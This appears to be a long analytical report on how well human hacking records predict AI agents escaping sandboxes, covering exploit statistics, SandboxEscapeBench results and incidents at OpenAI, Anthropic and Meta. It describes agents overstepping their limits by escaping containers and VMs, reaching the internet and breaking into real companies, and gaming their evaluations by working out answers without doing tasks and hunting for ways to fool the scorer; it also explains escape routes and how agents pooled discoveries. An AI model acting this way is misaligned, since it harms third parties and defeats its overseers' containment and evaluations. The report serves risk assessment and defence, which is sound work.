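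The third bias arises because attackers choose the easiest route. An intruder who can get a password by phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message) has no reason to spend months attacking a hypervisor. A year with few reported escapes may mean that the hypervisor was strong, or only that phishing was easier. The io_uring figures show that people paid to attack the kernel also kept returning to the part that yielded results. Their neglect of other parts was not evidence that those parts were sound.

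Agents also take easy routes, and Vercel argued in announcing its challenge that one overlooked network path is enough for them. Closing such paths should lower the overall risk, but an agent that still tries to get out can then attack only the isolation software. It can't phish anyone, for example, if it can't send messages. The human record therefore understates the pressure on the hypervisor most for operators with the strictest network rules, because almost every human attacker had an easier option and these operators' agents would not.

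### Flaws that somebody knows and nobody has reported

Data on undisclosed flaws are scarce because the people who hold them have strong reasons to keep them secret. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained records from a private group of exploit developers, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits and their underlying flaws from 2002 to 2016. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied these records in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017).

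The flaws remained publicly unknown for an estimated average of 6.9 years after the group first found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, though agents may now be much faster.

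An operator's fully updated sandbox can still have a flaw that somebody has known about for years. In the three-factor estimate, the chance of a gap can therefore be substantial even when every publicly known flaw has been fixed.

The low rate of rediscovery also suggests that many flaws remain to be found. If a program has N flaws, all equally easy to find, and outsiders find 20 of them in a year (an invented figure), the chance that they find any particular flaw on the group's list is 20/N. If that chance is 5.7%, N is 20/0.057, or about 350. If the program had only 40 flaws, outsiders would have found half of the group's list in a year.

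This estimate is rough, partly because real flaws differ in how hard they are to find. It will be too low if everyone finds the same easy flaws first, and too high if the group searches where others don't. RAND's sample also came from a single group and covered many kinds of software, so its averages do not describe hypervisors in particular. A small, heavily reviewed program such as Firecracker could have far fewer flaws than a typical product in the sample.

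The sample also predates the use of language models to search for flaws. SC Media quotes Krell's prediction that over the next 12 to 18 months automated analysis will uncover more flaws that are 10 or 15 years old. If so, the rediscovery rate should rise well above 5.7%, and undisclosed flaws should lose their value sooner. That would eventually make sandboxes stronger than their past record suggests, if maintainers can keep up. So far some organisations cannot. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that pays for flaws in widely shared software, stopped accepting new reports because AI-assisted research had produced so many. The programme will therefore record fewer flaws while people are finding more.

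### What a record of zero escapes can prove

Suppose an operator had much better data than anyone has. In each of 300 comparable exposures, a capable attacker tried to escape the sandbox and failed, and any escape would have been discovered. The operator still could not conclude that the chance of an escape is zero.

If every attacker has the same chance *p* of escaping, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. A sandbox that fails 1% of the time would therefore have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of producing a perfect record. Statisticians call 1% the upper limit at 95% confidence. For *n* attempts without a failure, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, which here is 3/300 = 1%.

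The true escape rate may be far below the 1% limit, but 300 attempts without an escape are too few to show it. At a rate of 1%, an operator who starts a thousand runs a week, with an attempt in every run, would see about ten escapes a week. Lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take 30,000 attempts without an escape. Unnoticed escapes also raise the limit. If defenders would have detected only half of all escapes, the true rate could be as high as about 2% after 300 apparently clean attempts.

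All of this assumes that the next attacker resembles the previous 300. Suppose 290 of them were casual hackers with no realistic chance, and 10 were experts. For an agent as skilled as the experts, only those 10 attempts are relevant, and the upper limit becomes about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30%.) If the agent is more capable than any of the 300, their failures set no statistical limit on its chances, and more data about the same kinds of people would not help. The operator would need a separate reason to think the agent faces the same difficulties, such as a filter that stops it from reaching the vulnerable code, however skilled it is.

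The same calculation shows that the size of the cloud record alone reveals little about how often escape attempts succeed. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker handles trillions of requests a month. Suppose a trillion requests passed without a single escape. The limit would be three in a trillion, but only for an average request, and almost all requests come from customers who are not attacking anything. If one request in a billion was part of a separate, serious attempt to escape, the record contains 1,000 attempts and the limit is 0.3%. If it was one in a hundred billion, the record contains ten attempts and the limit is 26% again. To choose between these figures, Amazon would have to know how many of its customers had tried to escape.

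## Starting inside the sandbox instead of outside it

An AI agent can run commands inside its sandbox from the start because its operator wants it to, while most human hackers have to work for that ability. This difference undermines figures on how often outsiders break into companies as evidence about agents. It matters little for evidence from people who set out to escape from sandboxes, because they started inside too.

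### The stages an agent skips

In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker first chooses a company to target, finds out what software it runs, and gathers machines, accounts and tools. The attacker then gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in an internet-facing server. Once able to run code on one machine, the attacker tries to gain root access, which is full control of that machine, and to move on to others. If the first machine is a container or a virtual machine, moving on may require escaping it, though a password found inside often works just as well.

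| Stage | Intruder from the internet | Contestant or researcher attacking a sandbox | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what software the target runs | Must do it from outside | Knows from the rules, or chose the software | Can look from inside |
| Gather machines, accounts and tools | Must do it | Has them already | Has only what the sandbox provides |
| Get in | Must do it | Skips it | Skips it |
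| Run code | Must achieve it | Starts with it | Starts with it |
| Break the isolation | Only if nothing easier works | Must do it | Must do it, unless an opening will do |
| Reach other systems | Usually must do it | Skips it | Must do it if what it wants is elsewhere |

Invented numbers illustrate how much the skipped stages matter. Suppose one in a hundred attacks on companies ends with the attacker's code running in a VM, one in ten of those attackers tries to leave the VM, and one in twenty of those who try gets out. That is one escape per 20,000 attacks. An operator who applied that figure to an agent would underestimate its chance of escape by a factor of 100, because the agent starts inside the VM, which only one attack in a hundred reaches. If the agent is also certain to try, the right figure is one in twenty and the error grows to a factor of 1,000, but the extra factor of ten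 comes from the agent's behaviour, not its starting point.

Even that figure may not suit every agent. Human attackers who get past a company's outer defences have usually shown some skill, whereas an agent is placed inside without having to show any. One in twenty is therefore probably too high for a weak model, but there is little reason to lower it for a model that is already good at finding and exploiting flaws.

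Escape bounties such as kernelCTF and kvmCTF, and research on escapes such as Wilhelm's attack on KVM, need no such correction because they have no entry stage. Some contestants even start with more access than an agent would have. kernelCTF gives them an ordinary user account, which can make system calls that a container's filter may block, so a flaw they exploit there may be out of reach for an agent in a tightly filtered container.

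### What the agent has and what it lacks

An agent's most useful asset is usually a shell, which lets it run commands and programs. In the VM experiment, the engineer at Trail of Bits let the agent download software, read source code, build tools, debug programs and do research, according to CyberInsider. Coding agents normally have these permissions, which are also most of what someone needs to develop an exploit.

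The agent can also learn a lot about its surroundings. In a container, it shares the host's kernel and can usually read the version number directly, while an outsider would have to guess it from how a server responds. The agent learns less in a VM, because it sees the VM's kernel rather than the host's. Contestants get this information too, since the rules specify the target.

Agents also differ from contestants because they are allowed to use certain services. The targets in kernelCTF and kvmCTF don't include a package server, but an agent often has both a connection to a service and a valid login. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for the package server so that they could install software.

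The agent may also make contact with other agents. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the OpenAI incident on the company's premises. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes that all used one package server, and that roughly 1,200 of them found each other there.

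A human attacker has other advantages:

- **Outside machines.** A hacker can rent servers in several countries and attack from any of them. When OpenAI's agents first tried to open accounts and request data at Hugging Face, the site rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.
- **A copy of the target.** A contestant can install the same hypervisor at home and crash it a hundred times before the real attempt. An agent usually has to practise on the machine it is running on, where a crash may end its run. OpenAI's agents found a partial substitute. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest, and others recruited agents with little of their budget left for this purpose.
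- **Bought exploits.** Criminals and governments can pay for a zero-day, but an agent normally has no money. During one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model needed a phone number to open an email account, tried several ways to obtain funds for one, and failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may never learn who a hacker is. An operator knows which model it started and can usually trace an action to a particular run.
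- **Freedom to wait.** Someone who finds no way through a hypervisor in March can come back in June, when another flaw has become public. An agent's run ends. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents on the OpenAI message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Yet a week later, agents from a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator control. Shared storage can let one agent continue where another stopped.

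Most of these disadvantages shrink once the agent can use the internet. It can then look for outside machines, leaked passwords and published exploits, and it can store its work somewhere the operator doesn't control. Internet access therefore also makes the isolation software easier to attack. Trail of Bits let its agent fetch code and research papers, so the result is weaker evidence about a sandbox without such access, where an agent would have to rely on what it already knew.

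### How OpenAI's agents got out

The agents' escape at OpenAI is the best available test of starting inside the sandbox, because the agents met several barriers and the company has published an account with dates. Each agent ran in its own container, while OpenAI controlled the network separately. The agents could not contact the public registries where programmers publish software, so they got the software they needed through an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement partly to reduce direct contact with the outside.

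On May 8, an agent in a training run had a task that required files it could not reach. It tried and failed to make the package server contact the internet on its behalf. A reviewer checking the server the next day could have recorded one attack and no escape. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet through a similar kind of flaw, partly by using information that agents had left for one another on the server.

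That same day, other agents misused a second permitted service, a cache that let some research workloads read web content under central controls. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. The relay forwarded requests to other addresses, which gave the agents a much freer connection than the read access they had been granted. OpenAI has no evidence that this misuse contributed to the July attack.

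OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, after agents had taken administrator control of it. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, this time through a separate zero-day in the server. The first runs in the main set of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed, which covers the July attack, had started only about three hours earlier.

On July 9 an agent gained root access to the virtual machine (VM) that surrounded its testing sandbox. A second agent independently got the same access later that night. It then tried to contact the internet from the VM, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent later got around these controls through the package server and reached the internet. OpenAI's report doesn't explain how either agent took over the VM.

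Agents had reached the internet in May, and again on July 8, before any agent is known to have controlled the VM. A flawless container would not have kept them off the internet, because they could reach it through the package server. Even after the second agent broke through the inner layer of isolation, it needed the package server to get further.

The isolation itself also performed badly. Two agents got out of the inner sandbox on the same day, and on July 19 agents in another run used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from a container to its host. An escape rate can't be calculated from these cases because OpenAI has not published how many agents tried to take over the VM. The company reports no agent breaking out through a hypervisor during the incident. The hypervisor might have withstood an attack, but agents that already had internet access had little reason to attempt one.

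Willison points out that JFrog's release notes for one version of the package server list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. By comparison, KVM had existed for more than ten years before Wilhelm published his escape through it. The comparison is loose, because some of the eight flaws may not have offered a way out, and researchers may have found KVM escapes that they never published. Still, it suggests that an operator's confidence in a hypervisor is not a reason to trust the services beside it.

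Evidence from company break-ins is relevant to those services. An agent attacking a package server, like an outsider attacking a company's web server, has to find a flaw in a program that answers requests from other machines. Such servers have a long and mostly poor record against human attackers. If anything, that record understates the danger from an agent, which may already have a valid login and access to the internal network. An operator can therefore use break-in statistics when deciding whether to permit a service, even while setting them aside when judging a hypervisor.

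After the incident, OpenAI changed both parts of its containment by requiring its research workloads to run in microVMs and removing the package server from that environment.

### The same agents as outsiders

Once on the internet, the agents had to find credentials, get in, run code and spread, like any other intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". Willison reports the company's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits, and that speed was the main difference.

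OpenAI's timeline gives some idea of how long the earlier stages of an attack take. On the morning of July 10, an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials with the others. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server about 30 hours later, then gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 more hours. Getting in took more than twice as long as spreading. This is a single case involving hundreds of agents, but it shows how much of an attack an agent can skip when the operator gives it a shell.

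The agents also had to find a machine to attack from. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running an application that accepted requests without a login. The agents exploited it to gain root access inside the customer's container, then attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

Modal's statement fits the rest of OpenAI's account, in which the weakness was in the customer's application and the barrier around the container stayed intact. But it is only weak evidence that this barrier is strong. The agents were looking for a machine with an internet connection, and inside the container they already had one. OpenAI says they used it to relay requests, move data and work on Hugging Face's systems, and lists no attack on Modal's host. They may have stayed in the container because, like many human intruders in the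 cloud, they had nothing to gain by escaping.

### Tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model reached the internet and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

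All three incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, an invented target company shared its name with a real website. Across four runs Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

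Anthropic writes that the OpenAI models exploited a novel flaw to escape isolation, while the Claude models in these cases went out "via an open path". It also says that Claude did not deliberately try to escape in any of the runs. The Claude models still gained outside access that the operator had not intended, and an operator who counts only breaches of the isolation software would miss all three incidents.

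Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended with unauthorised access to somebody's systems. This does not mean that containment worked 99.996% of the time, because a run that only reached the internet would not be counted among the six. The models also did not have to defeat any isolation software to get out, so the rate does not measure how often an agent would succeed against a sandbox with its network closed.

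Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the company says a misconfiguration by Irregular inadvertently gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites people familiar with the matter who say the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta has published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and its statement does not explain what the misconfiguration was.

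Meta's case adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same outside tester was involved in all four incidents at Anthropic and Meta. If one faulty way of setting up test environments caused all four, they would be a single failure that several models encountered. They would then be strong evidence that such mistakes can go unnoticed for months, since Anthropic's earliest incident dates to April, but weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

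The human record does cover what these models did once they were online. Anthropic says that Claude relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Hackers have used such methods against companies for decades. But we can't estimate from the human record how likely an operator is to leave a test environment connected by mistake. That depends on the operator's own habits, and the operator would learn more by checking the network before each test than from any study of hackers.

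The Trail of Bits experiment is more useful evidence about the isolation itself than any of these incidents. Trail of Bits reports three escapes, the last after the engineer had rebuilt QEMU and its dependencies from the latest source code. Closing a package server would not have removed the flaws the agent used.

The accidental escapes make openings look like the main danger, but the deliberate test shows that the isolation can fail too. This contrast comes partly from how cases become public. When an agent leaves through an opening and harms another company, that company may speak up, or the operator may have to inform it. If an agent takes over its VM and goes no further, there is no outside victim to speak up or be informed. OpenAI disclosed the two July 9 takeovers in a report it wrote because of the attack on Hugging Face. Similar takeovers elsewhere could easily have stayed private,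 so the published cases probably understate how often agents break the isolation.

### How far each kind of evidence shifts

An AI agent starts inside the sandbox, so an operator who uses escape rates from attacks that start outside should divide them by the share of attackers who get their code running inside. If one in a hundred does, the operator should multiply the escape rate by 100. Few operators could estimate that share well, so when judging a hypervisor they would do better to use evidence from people who started inside instead.

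The multiplier for that evidence is close to one. It could be lower for an agent that has no internet access and no copy of the target to practise on. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same attacker with and without internet access and a practice copy, so any estimate of the reduction is a guess. A reduction by a factor of two or three seems more plausible than one by a factor of 100, because the agent and the contestant still have to solve the same technical problem.

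| Human evidence | What it can help to judge | Direction of the shift for an agent | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on companies from outside | The isolation software | Up | Large, often tenfold to a thousandfold |
| Attacks on servers that outsiders can reach | A permitted service | Up | Small, but larger if the agent has a login |
| Bounties and contests for escapes | The isolation software | None, or down | Close to one, perhaps two or three times lower for a sealed agent |
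| Research on container and VM escapes | The isolation software | None, or down | The same as for bounties |
| Public clouds | The isolation software, if set up the same way | None | One, because customers also start inside |

These multipliers correct only for where the attacker starts. Each applies to one part of the sandbox, so an operator who permits a package server needs separate estimates for the hypervisor and the server. The server estimate was the relevant one for the agents that reached the internet on May 26 and July 8.

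## Time and number of attempts

People who attack a sandbox eventually run out of time or money, or find an easier target. An operator may start the same agent a thousand times in a week and let some of those runs last for days. If a sandbox fails once in every thousand serious attempts and fifty expert teams have tried it, probably none of them will have escaped, but an agent run a thousand times might escape within the week.

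Whether it lasts depends on the kind of extra effort. A longer run lets one agent finish work that a shorter run would have cut off. More parallel runs give the agent fresh starts, which help when success depends partly on luck, such as which part of the system it examines first. Agents that share what they learn across runs can divide the work and build on one another's partial results, as people in a team do.

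### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

The best data on longer and repeated runs come from SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container-escape tasks that Marchand and colleagues built at Oxford University and UK AISI. Four of the planted weaknesses involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the software that sets up and runs a container, and six the host's kernel. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs, and the others are software flaws made public between 2016 and 2024.

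The container runs inside a virtual machine (VM) with no known flaws, so an agent that gets out of the container is still confined. The agent succeeds if it reads a piece of text stored in the VM. It has a shell, usually with full control inside the container, and an internet connection but no search tool. Its instructions are to escape, but they don't identify the weakness. In the original test, nine models each attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and nobody monitoring them.

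A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional experienced in container escapes would need to complete them. The estimates range from under ten minutes at level 1 to one or two hours at level 5. Two other experts rated the tasks separately, and no two of the three experts' ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the best models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in about half of their runs. Both succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2 and about 40% of the time at level 3, and the main text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5. The newer GPT-5.2, which often gave up early, escaped in only 27% of its runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 18%. The paper notes that the misconfigurations in the easy tasks can easily arise in developer tools and hastily built tests.

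### Longer runs

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run cost about a dollar, so an operator or an attacker could easily afford a much larger budget.

The smooth rise is an average over 18 different tasks, and Marchand and colleagues warn that success on a single flaw may not rise smoothly. If each task takes some minimum amount of work, and those minimums vary widely, the average will climb steadily as the budget grows, even though success at each task jumps from almost never to almost always. So if agents fail to escape an operator's one sandbox with 100,000 tokens, the jump may come at 200,000 or may never come.

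Two of the tasks illustrate when one long run helps more than several short ones. In one, the container had an overly broad permission to read files, and the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens. That suggests the task needs a fixed amount of work, and that an agent with a smaller token budget could not complete it however many times it tried. In the other, the container could see the host's processes, and the successful runs ranged from short to long. Luck seems to have mattered more there, so several short runs could do better than one long one.

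Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than 10% of Opus 4.5's successes took over 100. A strict message limit would have prevented some escapes, but not most.

Soon after releasing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's results for each task.

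| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that succeeded | Tasks solved with one run each, on average | Tasks solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 8.8 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% | 9.2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 11.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 11.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 12.4 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 15.2 | 18 |

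The 52% in the table for Opus 4.5 is 44 successes in the 84 runs that finished. The paper's text gives two other overall figures, 49% and 56%, which appear to count different things. The 49% fits 44 successes in the 90 planned runs. The 56% fits 10 of the 18 tasks solved at least once, although the text calls it a share of "samples", a word it otherwise uses for runs. There is also a discrepancy about the hardest tasks, because the updated results include two successes in five runs by Opus 4.5 on one level-5 task. Without that task, it would have solved nine of the 18, or 50%.

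The choice of figure affects how fast agents seem to be improving. Comparing 49% for Opus 4.5 with 100% for Mythos Preview sets a share of runs against a share of tasks. In under five months, the rate rose from 52% to 84% counted by runs and from 56% to 100% counted by tasks. The model and the budget changed at the same time, so neither comparison shows how much of the rise came from the better model and how much from the larger budget.

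On the harder tasks, the newer models' success rose log-linearly and then levelled off, largely because agents crashed their own sandboxes. The plateau may therefore not reflect a limit on the models' ability.

The update also casts doubt on whether human difficulty ratings predict how hard a task is for an agent. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of its runs at level 5 but only 30% at level 4. Level 4 has just two tasks, so this might be due to which tasks the researchers chose. Still, an operator can't assume that an escape that would take a specialist longer will also take an agent longer.

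### What planted flaws cannot show

Because the researchers planted a weakness in every task, the results don't show how often a carefully maintained sandbox has one. An operator who has fixed every known flaw can't estimate the probability of escape by extending the log-linear curve to 100 million tokens, because the curve applies only when there is a weakness to find.

Finding an unknown flaw is also a different task. Descriptions of the planted flaws were published long before the test, so a model may have learned some of them in training. During development, one model recalled a publicly known default key and the web address where it was stored. The benchmark also leaves out hypervisors, so an operator can learn little about a VM or microVM from its success rates.

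The test may understate what agents can do because the agents were fairly simple. Marchand and colleagues expect that memory lasting beyond a single run, web search or better planning tools could improve the results. UK AISI has kept a private set of tasks, which should help it tell whether later models are recalling published answers.

### Repeating the attempt

If each run independently has a 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After 10,000 runs, an escape is practically certain.

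Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a flaw the agent can find, and that if it does, each run finds and uses the flaw 1% of the time. The average chance per run is the same, since 0.1 × 0.01 is 0.1%. But nine times in ten there is nothing to find, and the thousandth run then fails just as the first one did. The chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is

P(escape) = *g* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*)

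where *g* is the chance that a usable flaw exists and *f* is the chance that a run finds and uses it if it does. However large *n* becomes, the total cannot rise above *g*.

| Number of runs | Every run has an independent 0.1% chance | 10% chance of a flaw, which each run finds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

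The two cases look almost the same after ten runs, so an operator can't tell from a short test which one applies. After 1,000 runs they differ by a factor of six. Extra attempts use up existing flaws without creating new ones.

GPT-5's results in SandboxEscapeBench resemble the second case, because repeated attempts gained it almost nothing. If every run at every task had a 49% chance of success, five runs would solve a task about 97% of the time, and GPT-5 should have solved 17 or 18 of the 18 tasks. It solved nine, eight of them in all five runs and one in four of the five, and it failed every run at the other nine.

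Repetition helped the later models more. With one run per task, Mythos Preview would have solved about 15 tasks on average, and with five it solved all 18. GPT-5.5 gained the most, going from an average of 11.6 to 15. These gains, of 29% at most, can't simply be applied to a strong sandbox, because the models solved many of the tasks on the first try and had little room to improve. Repetition helps most when success is possible but unlikely. Mythos Preview solved one level-4 task in only one of five runs, so an operator who tested it once would probably have seen it fail.

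Copies of one model also resemble each other more than fifty human teams do. Wijk and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's agents set up the agents' main message board without knowing that other agents had started one elsewhere on the package server about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal inboxes independently, about five hours apart. If copies of a model have the same ideas, they probably also overlook the same flaws.

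GPT-5's failures don't prove that more runs would have been useless. It completed only about five runs at each of the nine unsolved tasks, too few to distinguish a low success rate from zero. All 44 runs failed, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% per run. At that rate, at least one of a hundred runs at a task would almost certainly succeed.

Mythos Preview later solved all nine tasks, so they did contain flaws. This means *g* in the formula depends on the agent and its budget as well as the sandbox. More runs of GPT-5 could exploit only the flaws that GPT-5 was able to find in 2.5 million tokens. A longer run or a better model can find more of the flaws, up to all of them.

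Clean runs can also lower the operator's estimate of *g*. In the example with a 10% chance of a flaw, 300 failed attempts would lower the estimate to about 0.5%, because an agent that finds the flaw in 1% of runs would probably have found it by then. If each run had only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the flaw, the same 300 failures would lower the estimate only to 9.7%. As with the human record, only serious attempts by comparably able attackers count as evidence.

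The 10% ceiling also assumes that the sandbox stays the same. Unlike repeated attempts, updates can create new flaws. Suppose an operator changes the sandbox every month, and each new version has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that the agents will find. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%.

### Runs that share what they learn

Agents gain the most from sharing discoveries when an escape requires several of them. Suppose a sandbox has three flaws, an escape requires all three, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents working separately will do so is about 0.12%. If the 1,200 agents pool their discoveries perfectly, they are almost certain to find all three. If the sandbox lacks even one of the flaws, the agents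 can't escape whether or not they share discoveries.

The OpenAI incident is the largest known case of agents pooling what they found. Roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted over a thousand times. Wijk and colleagues also report that within four hours the agents had a general method for working out the test answers without doing the tasks.

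The agents passed on unfinished work as well as results. About ten hours after starting the board, one agent found another with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of notes. The second agent took over the research and then coordinated hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. An agent with a short run could therefore contribute to work that needed a long one.

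Different agents also made the breakthroughs in the attack on Hugging Face. One found working credentials and later a way to make the company's servers reveal files. A second reproduced that method and posted it on the board, and a third was the first to run its own commands on the servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before the file-reading method was confirmed, and more than 90% were afterward. About 700 agents joined in all.

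A count like that can mislead an operator who uses it to estimate a success rate. If 700 of 1,200 isolated agents each found their own way into a system, the system would be very weak. But if the 700 used methods that a few of them discovered, the count mostly measures how fast those methods spread. Statistically, agents that share their discoveries are closer to one large attempt than to 1,200 small ones, though the group may be much more capable than any single agent.

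It is hard to say how much more capable the group was than a single agent. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they say this is difficult to establish without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. Agents sometimes undid each other's work.

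The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, so hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around this check. OpenAI had not set one up, and the answers the agents had worked out in the first few hours would have passed. They found no general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated. Some also searched Hugging Face's network for a connection to the machines that hosted their tasks, and found no evidence of one. If none existed, a larger group could have searched faster but still would not have found one.

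Agents can leave information for others to use after they have stopped. In May, notes left on the package server helped later agents reach the internet. Replacing the server in early July wiped the messages, but agents started a new board within a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of this activity had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. It does not say that training taught the model to look for them again. If training did, clearing the shared storage would not be enough to make later runs independent of earlier ones.

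### Human groups and calendar time

People often have more calendar time than agents. A run of several days is long for an agent, while specialists can study one hypervisor for years and return to it whenever a new version comes out. The exploit developers in RAND's study typically needed 22 days to write an exploit. An agent whose run ends after a day would not have enough time, unless it works much faster or leaves notes for its successors.

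Agents can be more persistent than human attackers within the time they have. In SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped trying before its budget ran out, although several other models stopped early. Human attackers often leave an unpromising target for an easier one, but an agent that can't reach any other target has no reason to.

Well-funded human groups also have years, colleagues and patience, so the record of human attacks arguably already covers attackers as persistent as any agent. This is a good argument against a large correction for persistence alone. But such groups seldom publish, so we can't tell from the public record whether their years of work on a hypervisor succeeded or failed.

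The reply also applies only to the targets that such groups choose. Because years of specialist work are expensive, a government or criminal group will spend them where success gives access to many valuable machines. KVM is an obvious candidate. Experts may never have spent even a week examining a package server inside one company's test environment, or a proxy that its engineers recently wrote.

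Agents can provide that kind of attention for little money. If 1,000 runs each did as much as a specialist does in two hours, they would do about a year's work for one person. Runs in SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar each with its original budget, so 1,000 would cost about $1,000. The runs would achieve less than this suggests, because copies of a model repeat much of each other's work. Runs of 100 million tokens would also cost far more. Even so, an operator who starts 1,000 runs a week could be giving an obscure internal server more scrutiny than it has ever had from human attackers.

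The correction for effort therefore depends on how much effort the target has already survived. If expert groups have attacked a hypervisor for years, extra runs by agents no more skilled than those groups may add little risk. A component that nobody has seriously attacked may have no known breaches, but that is no evidence that it will survive a thousand determined attempts.

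## How fast flaws are patched

Years of expert attention can make a hypervisor hard to attack, but once someone publishes a flaw in it, an attacker only has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain access. If the operator installs the fix on the host before the exploit is ready, the flaw is harmless. Sandboxes have probably held up well against people partly because people have often needed weeks to build an exploit, giving operators time to install the fix.

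### The opening between disclosure and repair

Once a flaw is public, an attacker can use it against an operator's host from the day they finish building an exploit until the day the host is patched. If the patch arrives after 30 days, an attacker who needs 20 days to build an exploit has 10 days to use it, and one who needs a single day has 29. Twenty days is realistic for people, since the exploit developers in RAND's study took a median of 22.

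| Days until the fix arrives | Opening for an attacker who needs 20 days | Opening for an attacker who needs 1 day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 days | 59 days | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 days | 29 days | 2.9 |
| 21 | 1 day | 20 days | 20 |
| 7 | None | 6 days | No finite ratio |
| 1 | None | None | Neither has an opening |

An attacker's speed matters most against operators who patch fairly quickly. An operator who takes two months to patch is exposed to both fast and slow attackers for most of that time. One who always patches within a week fixes each flaw before a slower attacker can exploit it, and could go years without trouble from known flaws. That record would not be evidence of how the operator would fare against an attacker who needs only a day to exploit a flaw.

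If 12 usable flaws become public at random times in a year, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − e^(−12*w*/365), where *w* is the length of the opening in days. With a 30-day patch delay, that chance is 28% for the slower attacker and 61% for the faster one. A 7-day delay lowers these to zero and 18%. The operator still has to add the chance of a zero-day.

Attackers can also start work on a flaw before it is announced. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the maintainers patched Januscape, the 16-year-old KVM flaw, in June 2026. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) dates the public disclosure to July 6. Linux's source code is public, so anyone who read the change in June and understood what it fixed could have started on an exploit before the disclosure.

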